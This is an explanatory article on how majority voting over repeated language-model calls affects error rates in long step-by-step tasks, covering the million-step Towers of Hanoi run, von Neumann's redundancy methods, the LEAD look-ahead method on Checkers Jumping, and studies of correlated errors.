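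In the worked example, the formula as written makes blocks of 100 steps about 19% cheaper than single steps. There are only about 10,500 blocks, so a lead of two gives a 96% chance of success. This saving depends entirely on the assumption that there is a single rival. A block of 100 steps can go wrong in at least 100 places, and each of these mistakes produces a rival of about the same strength. Counting all these rivals, the blocks need a lead of three and cost more than single steps. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption favours long blocks.

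The formula leaves out two other effects of block size. Every call must repeat the rules and the state, so single steps use more input text than blocks do. On the other hand, the formula assumes that p is constant within a block, whereas Raju and Netrapalli found that errors become more likely as an answer gets longer. The best size for short blocks therefore has to be measured, but for blocks of thousands of steps, the exponential factor outweighs any reduction in input text.

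### What do the assumptions do to the result?

The formula assumes that all of a model's errors give the same wrong answer, so it overestimates the error rate for individual steps. If the errors split evenly between two wrong answers, each is half as likely to get any given vote. When an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the chance that either wrong answer wins is then about a quarter of what the formula gives.

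Voting can work even when p is below 0.5 if the wrong replies are split among several answers. A right answer that appears 40% of the time will usually win if each wrong answer appears only 10% of the time. If all the wrong replies agree, however, requiring a lead of three votes reduces a 40% success rate to 23%, and larger leads reduce it further. *LEAD* reports that on some steps of another puzzle, voting settles on the same wrong answer.

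Assuming that every step is equally difficult is more dangerous, because it makes the estimate too optimistic. Suppose a model has an average error rate of 0.2%, but all its errors fall on 1% of the steps, where it errs 20% of the time. A lead of three votes should then produce about 160 wrong moves in the twenty-disk puzzle, compared with fewer than 0.01 if the errors are spread evenly. With the concentrated errors, the run would need a lead of nine.

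A closely related assumption is that samples are independent. Repeated calls with the same prompt don't influence one another, but their errors can still coincide more often than the average error rate implies, because some prompts are harder than others. Formulas that ignore this overstate the chance of success, most of all at temperature 0, where extra votes add little evidence.

Low temperatures have a similar drawback. They may reduce the average error rate but raise it on the hardest steps, because a model that gives a wrong token slightly more probability than the right one will then choose the wrong one more consistently.

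Exact matching matters little for Towers of Hanoi, where each step has one right move and one way to write it. When the answer is a sentence or a piece of code, right answers can differ in wording and split the vote. The formula will then overestimate how often the vote is right if p counts all acceptable answers together. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide which answers mean the same thing, but the calculation would then have to include that model's errors.

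### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced a similar problem with early computers, whose vacuum tubes often failed. In his Caltech lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could give reliable results if each part misfired independently with a fixed probability ε.

One of von Neumann's methods was to run three copies of a circuit and have another part take the majority of their outputs. That part can misfire too, so the final result is never more reliable than that part, and voting reduces errors only if the chance of a misfire, ε, is below one in six. In MAKER, an ordinary program counts the votes and makes practically no mistakes, so there is no such lower limit on the final error rate. If there is only one competing wrong answer, voting helps as long as the model is wrong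 less than half the time.

A reliable vote counter also keeps the number of calls in MAKER manageable. After each vote, the software passes one accepted state to all the calls for the next step, so a task of s steps takes about 3s calls when the winning answer needs a lead of three votes. Von Neumann could not trust any single copy, so his method roughly tripled the number of parts for each further operation in a chain. He calculated that a chain of 160 operations would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe.

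Von Neumann therefore proposed a second method, in which a bundle of many wires carries each signal. The machine reads a bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and as "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, additional parts push the bundle back towards all on or all off, much as a vote in MAKER replaces several differing answers with one. His example was a machine of 2,500 tubes, each acting once every five microseconds, that was meant to run for eight hours between errors. With parts that misfire 0.5% of the time, it would need about 14,000 wires per bundle.

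Bundles of this size were impractical with the technology of the time. Increasing the bundle by a quarter, to 17,500 wires, would make the machine about 1,600 times as reliable. Von Neumann thought it plausible that, for a circuit that has to hold a signal for s cycles, the bundle need grow only in proportion to ln(s/η), where η is the acceptable chance of failure. The lead k in MAKER also grows logarithmically with the length of the task.

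Much of the later research on computing with unreliable parts also had to deal with unreliable memory. As Gács (1986) explains, stored information in such a machine decays unless the machine maintains it. MAKER keeps its accepted states in ordinary computer memory, where decay is not a practical concern, so a state can be corrupted only when a model copies it into a new answer.

Errors are less likely to be independent in MAKER than in von Neumann's design. Von Neumann's calculations require errors to fall at random among the wires, and he warned that a machine without enough mixing could perpetuate its errors. He therefore rearranged the wires in each bundle between operations. In MAKER, every vote on a step comes from the same model reading the same text, so a flaw in the model that this text exposes can affect all the votes at once.

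Recent theories of AI systems that make several model calls have the same difficulty. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that if causes of error shared by all voters can make them wrong more often than right, adding votes cannot reduce the error rate below a certain level. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, apply the mathematics of error-correcting codes to networks of models that check one another's work, but their theory does not cover confident wrong answers or correlated failures. Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant error probability unrealistic, since a part may fail more often with some inputs than with others.

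## What happened in the million-step run?

MAKER completed the twenty-disk puzzle with all 1,048,575 moves correct. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini for every call because it had been accurate and fairly cheap in their trials on a sample of steps. An answer needed a lead of three votes, so the software requested at least three replies to each step in parallel and requested more when the replies differed.

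The model generated its first reply to each step at temperature 0, so that the votes always included its most likely answer. It generated all later replies at 0.1, which allows only a little randomness.

The software discarded replies longer than 750 tokens. In the trials, the average reply was 538 tokens long. For the first two votes on each step, the researchers let the model write up to 2,048 tokens so they could study the long replies afterwards. Presumably they still kept those replies out of the vote.

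Neither the researchers nor Cognizant says how much the run actually cost or how long it took. The projected cost of $3,500 covers about 3.16 million calls, with about $2,700 going to their output of some 1.7 billion tokens. Discarded replies and the higher limit on the first two votes would have raised the actual cost, while sending the calls in large batches, for which OpenAI charges less, would have lowered it.

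### Did each step start from the previous answer?

In MAKER's design, each call receives the state that the previous vote produced, so the steps have to run in order. It is unclear whether the researchers ran the million steps this way. In earlier trials, they sent the model thousands of steps at once, each with a correct state computed in advance. They could have run the whole puzzle the same way, requesting votes on every step at once and then asking again about the steps that remained undecided.

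Parts of their account suggest that they did. They report how many of the million steps were still undecided after each round, and they describe the 2,048-token limit as a setting for the first two rounds. Other parts suggest that they ran the steps as a chain. Their animation shows the steps finishing in order, with about half done and half waiting at step 479,806, and Cognizant calls the steps "dependent". This evidence is inconclusive, because researchers can sort the votes of a chained run into rounds afterwards, and an animation can show results in order even if they arrived together.

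Time makes a batch more likely. If each step took five seconds, a chain of 1,048,575 steps would take 61 days.

The claim of zero errors holds whether the run was a chain, in which each step started from the previous step's answer, or a batch, in which the researchers supplied the correct state at every step. If the vote at each step came out right, its answer is identical to the state the researchers would have supplied for the next step, so both methods send the model the same million prompts. They would differ only after a mistake. In a chain, the next call would start from a wrong position and the rest of the run might be lost, whereas in a batch the mistake would affect only one step.

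The difference matters more to anyone who wants to use the method. When the answers to a task are unknown, nobody can supply the states in advance, so the steps have to run one after another. The operator would have to keep the process going for weeks, despite lost connections and any changes the provider makes to the model, and a batch would not have tested this.

### Which replies did the software throw away?

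MAKER discards a reply before voting if it shows a red flag, meaning that it is too long or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues expected such replies to be wrong more often. Each step is simple, so a long reply is probably a sign of confused reasoning, and a garbled answer suggests an earlier error in the reply. A call costs about a tenth of a cent, so the software can just call the model again.

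One reply to step 539,011 used all 2,048 tokens. Disk 1 had just moved onto disk 2, and the only legal move left was disk 3 onto disk 8. The model treated disk 2 as free to move, although disk 1 was on top of it, so it counted three legal moves when there should have been only one under the instructions. It went through the pegs repeatedly, wrote "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", and finally chose to move disk 2. The reply ended partway through the new state.

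The format check requires a move made up of three whole numbers, and a state made up of three lists that together contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. The second requirement tests more than format, because it also catches wrong answers in which the model lost a disk or wrote one twice while copying the lists. This works because the puzzle never gains or loses a disk. Software that votes on edits to a document, for example, would have no equally simple test.

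Discarding replies costs money, so the cost formula from the previous section needs one more term. If v is the share of replies that pass both checks, the whole task costs about

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

where c is again the cost of a call, s the number of steps and k the required lead. The success rate p now counts only the replies that pass. Suppose the checks raise p from 0.99 to 0.999. For a million steps, the required lead then falls from four votes to three, and the checks save money as long as they discard fewer than about a quarter of all replies.

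### Did the red flags help?

In the full run, about one in a thousand replies of up to roughly 700 tokens was wrong. Beyond that length, the error rate rose steeply to around 10%. By the cost formula alone, the length limit had almost no benefit, because long replies were so rare that including them would hardly have changed the average error rate, and the required lead would still have been three votes.

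The formula leaves out how often errors fall on the same step. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps whose first two votes were both wrong. They calculate that there should have been no more than one or two such steps if errors were spread evenly over the puzzle. (An expectation of two implies an error rate of about 0.14%, a little lower than the 0.22% they had measured in the trials.) They found far more with the high token limit, especially when they used the lenient program from their trials, which repairs badly formatted answers. The number fell with a low limit and the strict format check, though some repeated errors remained.

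If the first two votes at a step are for the same wrong answer, the software is at serious risk of accepting it. If the required lead were only two, the software would accept it immediately. With a required lead of three, one more vote for the wrong answer would be enough, while the right answer would need five more votes than the wrong one after those first two to win.

Part of the improvement is automatic, since a discarded reply can't be a wrong vote. The flags help only if the replacement replies are better, and the high accuracy of short replies suggests that they usually are. It's less certain that the same limit would help in other tasks. All the steps in this puzzle take about the same amount of work, so an unusually long reply is a sign of error. In a task where some steps need more work than others, a fixed limit could discard the most careful answers to the hardest steps.

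### How quickly did the votes agree?

After the first three rounds, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially until none remained, as the theory predicts. So nearly all the cost comes from the three votes that every step needs.

The last few steps took more votes than expected. At a success rate of 0.998 on every step, as in the previous section's example, the chance that at least one step in the puzzle would need more than seven votes was about one in five. One step took 18. If all the steps were equally easy, the chance of any step needing 18 or more votes would be less than one in 100 billion, so that step must have been much harder for the model than average.

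Meyerson and colleagues report that a simpler rule, accepting the first answer to get three votes, also solved the puzzle. This means the right answer was the first to reach three votes on every step, including the one that took 18 votes. They appear to have applied both rules to the same replies, so this isn't a second successful run. The result is not very surprising, because the simpler rule would have about a 92% chance of success if errors were evenly spread.

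### Step 10,241

The 18-vote race took place at step 10,241. Disk 1 had just moved from peg 2 to peg 0, which left the disks like this, listed from bottom to top:

| Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 19 18 17 16 15 12 1 | 13 | 14 11 10 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 |

Disk 1 has to stay where it is, so the only legal move is disk 2 onto disk 13. The votes split among three answers, all of which left peg 0 unchanged.

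| Answer | Move | Peg 1 afterwards | Peg 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | disk 2, peg 2 → 1 | 13 2 | 14 11 10 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 |
| B (wrong) | disk 13, peg 1 → 2 | – | 13 14 11 10 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 |
| C (wrong) | disk 13, peg 1 → 2 | – | 14 11 10 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 13 |

Answers B and C come from the same mistake. In the sample replies Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list for peg 2 from the wrong end, so it took disk 14, the bottom disk, to be the top one. It read the list for peg 0 correctly. The two replies then put disk 13 at opposite ends of peg 2's list. The researchers found no apparent reason why a few steps, including this one, were so much harder than the rest.

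Neither red flag could catch the mistake at step 10,241. At step 539,011, an error about which disks could move gave the model three legal moves, which contradicted its instructions, and the reply grew until it hit the limit. The error at step 10,241 led to no contradiction. If disk 14 really were on top of peg 2, moving disk 13 onto it would be legal, and it would be the only legal option that didn't move disk 1. The model could therefore reach its wrong answer quickly and in the right format. Both wrong states contain all twenty disks exactly once. The software could still have rejected them by checking that each peg's disks get smaller from bottom to top, but it didn't check this.

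The number of votes indicates how close the race was. With only two answers in play, a race to a three-vote lead always ends after an odd number of votes, so a race of 18 must have included votes for all three. If A, B and C received all the votes, only three final scores are possible:

| Right answer | Stronger wrong answer | Weaker wrong answer | Votes for the right move | Votes for the wrong move |
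|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

So the model chose the right move in only about half of these replies, compared with 99.8% on an average step. Answer A won partly because the software compares whole answers. B and C contain the same move but different states, so the votes for the wrong move were split. If the software had compared only the moves, the right move would have been at most two votes ahead after 18 votes, and might have been two behind.

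After the race ended, the researchers drew more replies, and A's lead kept growing. A was therefore probably the model's most common answer and not just a lucky winner. Even so, with vote shares like those in the table, the right answer would win such a race only about three times in four. This is a rough estimate from a single race, but it suggests that a repeat of the whole run with the same settings would have perhaps one chance in four of failing at this step alone. By contrast, the formula, which assumes that all steps are equally difficult, puts the chance of failure over the entire puzzle at less than 1%.

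### What can one run establish?

The run showed that a system built from fallible model calls can complete more than a million steps without an error. Before it, the longest error-free solutions of the puzzle by a language model had a few hundred moves, and it was unclear whether voting on each step would work as well in practice as in theory.

A single success is much weaker evidence of how often the system would succeed. If one voted decision in 350,000 were wrong, about one run in twenty would finish without an error. The result is therefore compatible with an error rate several hundred times the one in 124 million that the formula gives for a success rate of 0.998. The vote counts are more informative than the final result because they also show when a decision came very close to being wrong, as happened at step 10,241.

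Meyerson and colleagues report no second run with the same settings and no full run with another model. They also gave the model the procedure in every prompt, so the run tested execution but not planning. They call the result a "multi-agent advantage", by analogy with a quantum computer doing something an ordinary computer cannot. They and Cognizant both take this to mean that no single-agent system can solve the problem. But every "agent" in the run was a call to the same model with a different state in the prompt, and the comparison is with one long answer from a model without tools. A model that can write and run a program would not need MAKER for this puzzle. The claim also covers single-agent systems in general, but the evidence comes from models available in 2025.

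### Has anyone repeated it?

As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a repeat of the twenty-disk run. The closest experiments use the same puzzle to answer other questions.

*LEAD* also supplied the solution method, but it used a different model and puzzles with at most twelve disks, which take 4,095 moves. Its error rates for isolated steps can't confirm that voting succeeds a million times in a row.

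*Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes a multi-agent system that worked under looser rules than MAKER. It could reach the goal by any legal route, and only three things counted as errors: taking a disk from beneath another, putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and putting a disk back on the peg it came from. In MAKER's run, a single move off the shortest route would have counted as a failure. Success under the looser rules would not show that a system can follow a fixed procedure exactly.

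Theorists have cited the run but have not repeated it. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite it as an example of the principle behind their own theory, that splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can keep errors from building up. They carefully describe the result as "zero observed errors" and note that the resemblance is structural. Their theory relies on checks that settle an answer with certainty, while MAKER relies on repeated random samples.

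Meyerson and colleagues projected that a full run with gpt-oss-20B would cost about $1,700. Anyone can download that model, so other groups could repeat the run with exactly the same version. It would need a lead of six votes at each step, and its hard steps would probably be different, so a full run would also show whether races like the one at step 10,241 occur only with gpt-4.1-mini.

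## What happens when a model gets the same step wrong every time?

At step 10,241 of the million-step run, gpt-4.1-mini chose the right move only about half the time. The right answer won partly because the wrong votes split between two versions of the same mistake. Voting favours whichever answer a model gives most often, so if the wrong votes had all agreed and the model had been slightly less accurate, taking more votes would have made failure more likely.

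The next table uses the voting formula to give the chance that the right answer wins the vote on a step where all the wrong replies agree.

| Chance that one reply is right | No voting | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.5% | 0.0001% |

A single step with a 40% success rate can therefore ruin a long run. Even if the model got the other 1,048,574 steps of the twenty-disk puzzle right, a run that required a lead of three votes would finish without an error 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten would make the ordinary steps safer but reduce the chance of getting this step right to less than 2%.

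Meyerson and colleagues' method requires that no wrong answer to a step be more likely than the right one. They acknowledge that one step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail. Towers of Hanoi seems to have had very few such steps for gpt-4.1-mini. In *LEAD*, Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé, of Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, tested models on a puzzle that has more of them.

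### Checkers Jumping

The puzzle is Checkers Jumping, one of the four that Shojaee and colleagues used. In it, n red checkers on the left and n blue checkers on the right change places by sliding or by jumping over a checker of the other colour. Red checkers move only right and blue checkers only left.

Each checker has to travel n + 1 cells, which makes 2n(n + 1) cells in all. Every red checker also has to pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps of two cells each. The remaining 2n cells take one slide each. The total is n² + 2n moves, or (n + 1)² − 1. With two checkers of each colour, that makes eight:

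| Move | What moves | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | – | R R _ B B |
| 1 | red slides | R _ R B B |
| 2 | blue jumps | R B R _ B |
| 3 | blue slides | R B R B _ |
| 4 | red jumps | R B _ B R |
| 5 | red jumps | _ B R B R |
| 6 | blue slides | B _ R B R |
| 7 | blue jumps | B B R _ R |
| 8 | red slides | B B _ R R |

Pushkin and Abbé's prompt gives the model a method that requires no search. The model lists the legal moves and rejects any that would create one of three losing patterns: a gap followed by two reds, two blues followed by a gap, or a gap with blue on its left and red on its right. Checkers that have already reached their final places don't count. Any remaining move belongs to a shortest solution. After move 2 in the table, for example, the red checker beside the gap could legally slide to the right, but that would leave R B _ R B, which contains the third pattern and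 makes the puzzle unsolvable.

Each step here takes more work than a step in Towers of Hanoi, but the puzzle needs far fewer steps. It takes 143 moves with eleven checkers per side, 168 with twelve and 195 with thirteen.

### One long answer, restarts or isolated steps?

Pushkin and Abbé ran both puzzles with four reasoning models: OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both set to low reasoning effort, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking. The model always had the solution method and had to give the new state after every move. They compared three ways of dividing the work:

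- In single-pass generation, the model wrote the whole solution in one answer.
- With restarts, the model wrote as many steps as it chose to, and the software then put the latest state into a new prompt.
- With isolated steps, each call carried out one step and saw only the current state, as in MAKER but without voting.

Isolated steps generally worked best. Restarts also prevent the context from growing throughout the task, so the researchers conclude that isolating the steps matters more than limiting context length. The comparison only partly supports this, because a model that writes dozens of steps between restarts still has a longer context than a model that writes one.

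GPT-5.2 was an exception, doing better on larger puzzles with restarts than with isolated steps. Some steps were hard for it only when they came first in an answer. With restarts, it could begin at an easy step and continue through the hard one, whereas isolation made every step the first in its answer, including the hard ones.

### Where does voting stop working?

To find the hard steps, the researchers gave the model the correct state before each step and sampled many answers. In Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed low throughout. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had an error rate near zero, but a few had rates above 0.5. These hard steps appeared with twelve or more checkers per side for o4-mini, and with fifteen for GPT-5.2.

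The next table shows the share of runs, usually out of 50, that solved the puzzle. The last column is for a method the researchers designed to get past hard steps.

| Model and checkers per side | Moves | Isolated steps | Isolated steps, lead of 3 | Look-ahead method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
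| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

The method got a million steps in a row right in one puzzle but failed within 200 steps in another. The two tests used different models, but it probably matters more that errors were unevenly spread across steps. With eleven checkers, o4-mini solved 14% of the puzzles without voting, which would imply an error rate of about 1.4% per step if all steps were equally hard. At that rate, voting until one answer led by three should have solved more than 99.9% of the puzzles, but it solved 76%.

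The number of steps explains the GPT-5.2 results even less well. With voting, the model solved every puzzle at fourteen checkers, none at fifteen and 96% at sixteen, although the puzzle gets longer with each added checker. It did well at both even sizes and badly at both odd ones. That may be a coincidence, but each size presents the model with different boards, and it will fail if it consistently misreads just one of them.

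This makes a long task difficult to plan. Meyerson and colleagues could predict the cost of solving the twenty-disk puzzle from smaller puzzles because the error rate hardly changed as disks were added. But someone who had tested GPT-5.2 with fourteen checkers would have wrongly expected voting to work with fifteen.

### What goes wrong at a hard step?

In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini mostly chose the right move and then wrote down the wrong board, although choosing the move looks like the difficult part. Pushkin and Abbé tested this by asking it to find the move, carry out a given move, or do both, with 32 votes on each step. Its accuracy at doing both was close to its accuracy at carrying out a given move, so choosing the move added few errors. In Towers of Hanoi, it was carrying out the move that added few errors.

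At step 150 of the thirteen-checker puzzle, all 50 of o4-mini's replies gave the right move, but they split 33 to 17 between two versions of the resulting board. The usual mistake at such steps is to leave out a red checker from a long row of them just as another joins the row, which makes the board one cell too short.

This was one of the model's hardest steps, so the larger group was presumably the wrong one. If so, the right board would win a three-vote lead only about 12% of the time. Another step split 34 to 16, and the chance of passing both would be about 1%, which is consistent with the complete failure of voting at this size. The replies are also close to the worst case in the voting formula, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

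A board with thirteen checkers per side must always have 27 cells, so a program could catch this mistake by rejecting any board with 26. MAKER's format check for Towers of Hanoi similarly required every disk to appear exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé gave their voting baseline MAKER's three-vote lead but no red flags, and they say it is unclear how far red flags could catch consistent errors. Since a cell count should catch this one, their result is strong evidence against voting alone but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole.

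An ordinary program could also have applied each chosen move to the board, which would have removed most of o4-mini's errors in this puzzle. The researchers excluded tools because they wanted to study what the models could do without them. Their findings matter most for tasks where no program can update the state or recognise a bad one.

### Looking several steps ahead

The remedy in *LEAD*, short for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, gives the model more context only when its votes disagree. For each step, the software does the following:

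1. It asks for the next step several times in separate calls, each showing only the current state. In the main experiments, the number of calls equals the number of checkers per side.
2. If all the replies agree, it accepts the answer and moves on.
3. If they disagree, it asks the model to predict the next eight steps, once from the current state and once from the state before it. A prediction from the earlier state must reproduce the step that the software has already accepted. If it doesn't, the software asks again.
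4. It takes the disputed step from each prediction and counts it as a vote. It keeps requesting predictions until one answer leads by three.

The third instruction exploits the pattern behind GPT-5.2's success with restarts. In the fifteen-checker puzzle, the model's hardest step was number 63. Its accuracy there depended on where its answer began:

| Answer begins at | Chance of getting step 63 right |
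|---|---|
| Step 60 | 100% |
| Step 61 | 100% |
| Step 62 | 74% |
| Step 63 | 50% |

Answers that began at step 62 got that step right 74% of the time, and practically all of those also got step 63 right. The software has already accepted the right answer to step 62, so it discards the other 26%, and the remaining votes on step 63 are almost always right. Each round combines one of these votes with one from an answer that began at step 63, which is right half the time. As long as the first vote is right, the right answer either gains two votes on its rival or the gap stays the same, so the wrong answer never gets ahead.

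In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Pushkin and Abbé found that a correct first step makes the following steps more likely to be right, which they call positive conditioning. The effect was strong in GPT-5.2 and weaker in o4-mini, whose accuracy usually fell the further ahead it had to predict. Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy but raised it on the hardest steps, which is a good reason to look ahead only after a disagreement.

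The method raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76% on puzzles with thirteen checkers, and GPT-5.2's from zero to 100% on puzzles with fifteen. GPT-5.2 also solved 80% of puzzles with seventeen checkers, which take 323 moves. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 84% at fourteen checkers, 96% at fifteen and 60% at sixteen.

Looking back one state further brought no significant improvement. An earlier version of the paper found similar results with three or four starting states and only eight first-round replies. In that version, o4-mini again did worse with twelve checkers (52%) than with thirteen (80%), so the dip at twelve is probably real.

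The extra reliability takes many more calls. With thirteen checkers, the first round alone takes 13 replies for each of 195 steps, or 2,535 calls, while a plain vote with a lead of three can finish in 585. Each disagreement among the checkers adds look-ahead predictions eight steps long, some of which the software discards. At thirteen replies per step, a million-step task would need more than 13 million calls before any look-ahead.

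### When all the votes are wrong

The look-ahead method accepts a unanimous answer without further checks, so it can miss the steps on which a model is most consistently wrong. If a model makes the same mistake 80% of the time, thirteen replies will all contain it about 5% of the time. This rises to 25% if the model makes the mistake 90% of the time, and 51% at 95%. A false consensus is also hard to undo, because the software would then reject any prediction that contradicted the accepted step, including the correct ones.

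*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when it is better to check close votes and when it is better to check unanimous ones. In its model, nine voters each err 20% of the time in ordinary cases. One case in ten contains a shared flaw, such as a misleading source, that raises every voter's error rate. A separate checker, which errs 2% of the time, reviews about a quarter of all cases.

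| Voters' error rate in flawed cases | No checks | Check the close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% wrong | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 11.8% wrong | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, close votes are the best ones to check when the shared flaw misleads 80% of voters. At 90%, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, because the flawed cases now tend to produce large majorities, and a unanimous decision is wrong 24% of the time. A rule like the one in *LEAD* therefore depends on hard steps producing at least some disagreement. An operator can test whether they do beforehand by checking a sample of unanimous answers.

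Reasoning models may need that test more than others. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks from the same models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons, and the models gave about half as many different answers to open-ended questions. Reasoning can still be worthwhile if it makes errors rarer, but voting is less likely to correct the errors that remain.

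In harder subjects, the most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on a benchmark of hard science questions, comparing a majority vote over 64 samples with a single answer. Voting lowered accuracy on most of the questions. The study also tried two ways of deciding from a few samples which questions to vote on, but neither prevented the drop in accuracy.

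### How much can correlated votes achieve?

Researchers often describe votes that go wrong together as correlated. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found almost no dependence between repeated attempts at the same problem, so the correlation comes from some problems being harder than others.

Bay and Yearick separate two consequences that are easy to confuse. As the number of samples grows, a vote settles on the model's most common answer. Its accuracy can therefore approach only the share of problems on which that answer is right, which they call the modal ceiling. Correlation limits how much the samples reveal about a model's average accuracy. If two attempts at a randomly chosen problem have a correlation of ρ, then n attempts give as much information as

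n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on an AI mathematics competition, uses this formula to count votes. With a correlation of 0.3, it treats eight attempts as 2.6 effective votes. That number alone can't show whether voting will succeed. Consider two invented models that both have an average error rate of 0.2% per step and a correlation of about 0.2:

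- The first, an example from the section on voting, errs 20% of the time on one step in a hundred and never on the others. A lead of nine votes is enough for it to complete the twenty-disk puzzle reliably.
- The second makes the same mistake 60% of the time on about one step in 900, and errs about 0.13% of the time elsewhere. It would get the most common answer wrong on roughly 1,150 steps of the puzzle, and no lead could save it.

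Before a long run, it is more useful to look for steps where the most common answer is wrong than to calculate an average correlation.

A model of committees shows how a shared weakness can put a lower limit on errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, consider yes-or-no decisions. They represent each voter's judgement as the sum of a part common to all voters and a part of its own, both following a bell curve. A larger committee averages out the individual parts, but the common part stays. For voters who are each right with probability p > 0.5, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

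Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Here ρ is the correlation between the underlying judgements, so it isn't the same quantity as in Bay and Yearick's formula. The next table gives the lowest error rate that voting could reach.

| Correlation ρ | Voters who err 20% of the time | Voters who err 0.2% of the time |
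|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | practically zero |
| 0.3 | 6% | 1 in 13 million |
| 0.6 | 14% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.84 | 18% | 1 in 1,200 |

Li and Hai also measured these correlations with 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models judged whether claims had support, whether solutions to mathematics problems and computer programs were correct, and whether answers were true or common misconceptions. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and an average of 0.84, so taking the majority of three samples made almost no difference. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6.

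With a correlation of 0.6, the twenty-disk puzzle would contain about a hundred errors no matter how many votes MAKER took. The successful run suggests that gpt-4.1-mini's errors there were much less correlated, as does the earlier test in which it never failed the same step twice. A second call has the same knowledge as the first, so it probably won't correct a misconception, but it can easily avoid repeating a slip in copying a list. The formula is also only a rough guide to very rare errors, because it relies on the far tail of an assumed bell curve.

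### Would different models make different mistakes?

Pushkin and Abbé found that different models tend to get different steps of Checkers Jumping wrong. In the thirteen-checker puzzle, the distribution of errors over the steps differed much more between models than between two sets of answers from the same model.

Models can also differ in the mistakes they make. At two of GPT-5.2's hardest steps, the usual error was to add a blue checker to a long row of blue ones, whereas o4-mini tended to lose a red one. Both models seem to have trouble counting identical pieces in a row, but they go wrong on different boards. The reason training produced these weaknesses is unknown.

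The researchers suggest combining models, though they did not test it. Suppose the software picks one of three models at random for each vote. At a given step, one model is right 20% of the time and the other two are right 99% of the time, so each vote is right about 73% of the time. Even if all the wrong votes agree, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes 95% of the time, compared with 1.5% if the weak model votes alone. With the three models combined, requiring a larger lead would make the right answer more likely to win.

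Voting across different models works only if they don't share a hard step. Two models can make very different errors overall and still both fail on the same board, which is enough to ruin the run. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that weaker models can outvote the best one when they make the same mistakes. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This result may not carry over to copying a board, because questions about law test knowledge that models may learn from similar sources.

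### Changing the prompt or the way of choosing

Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt between votes or adding noise to it, in case the mistake is triggered by particular text, but they tried neither. *Model Capability Dominates* tested giving voters different strategies on competition mathematics, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The hypothesis was that this would make their errors less alike, and the paper concluded that it was wrong. Different strategies are a bigger change than different wording, but the result may not carry over to single steps. An olympiad problem may exceed a model's ability whatever the prompt, while a slip at one step of a known procedure could be more sensitive to the surrounding text.

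The look-ahead results somewhat support this possibility. GPT-5.2 solved step 63 reliably when it arrived there from an earlier board, but only half the time when it started there. Rewording the instructions would be a weaker test in Checkers Jumping, because every version would still contain the long row of identical letters.

The prompt could use a clearer notation that numbers the checkers, like the disks in Towers of Hanoi, or lists the cell number of each one. The model could then update one entry instead of copying a row of a dozen identical letters. This is only a proposal, and the numbers could cause new errors.

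Other researchers have tried to choose better among the answers a model has already given. One way is to weight each vote by the model's confidence, but Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark and found none that reliably beat a plain majority vote. With reasoning switched on, high confidence could be a sign that an answer was wrong.

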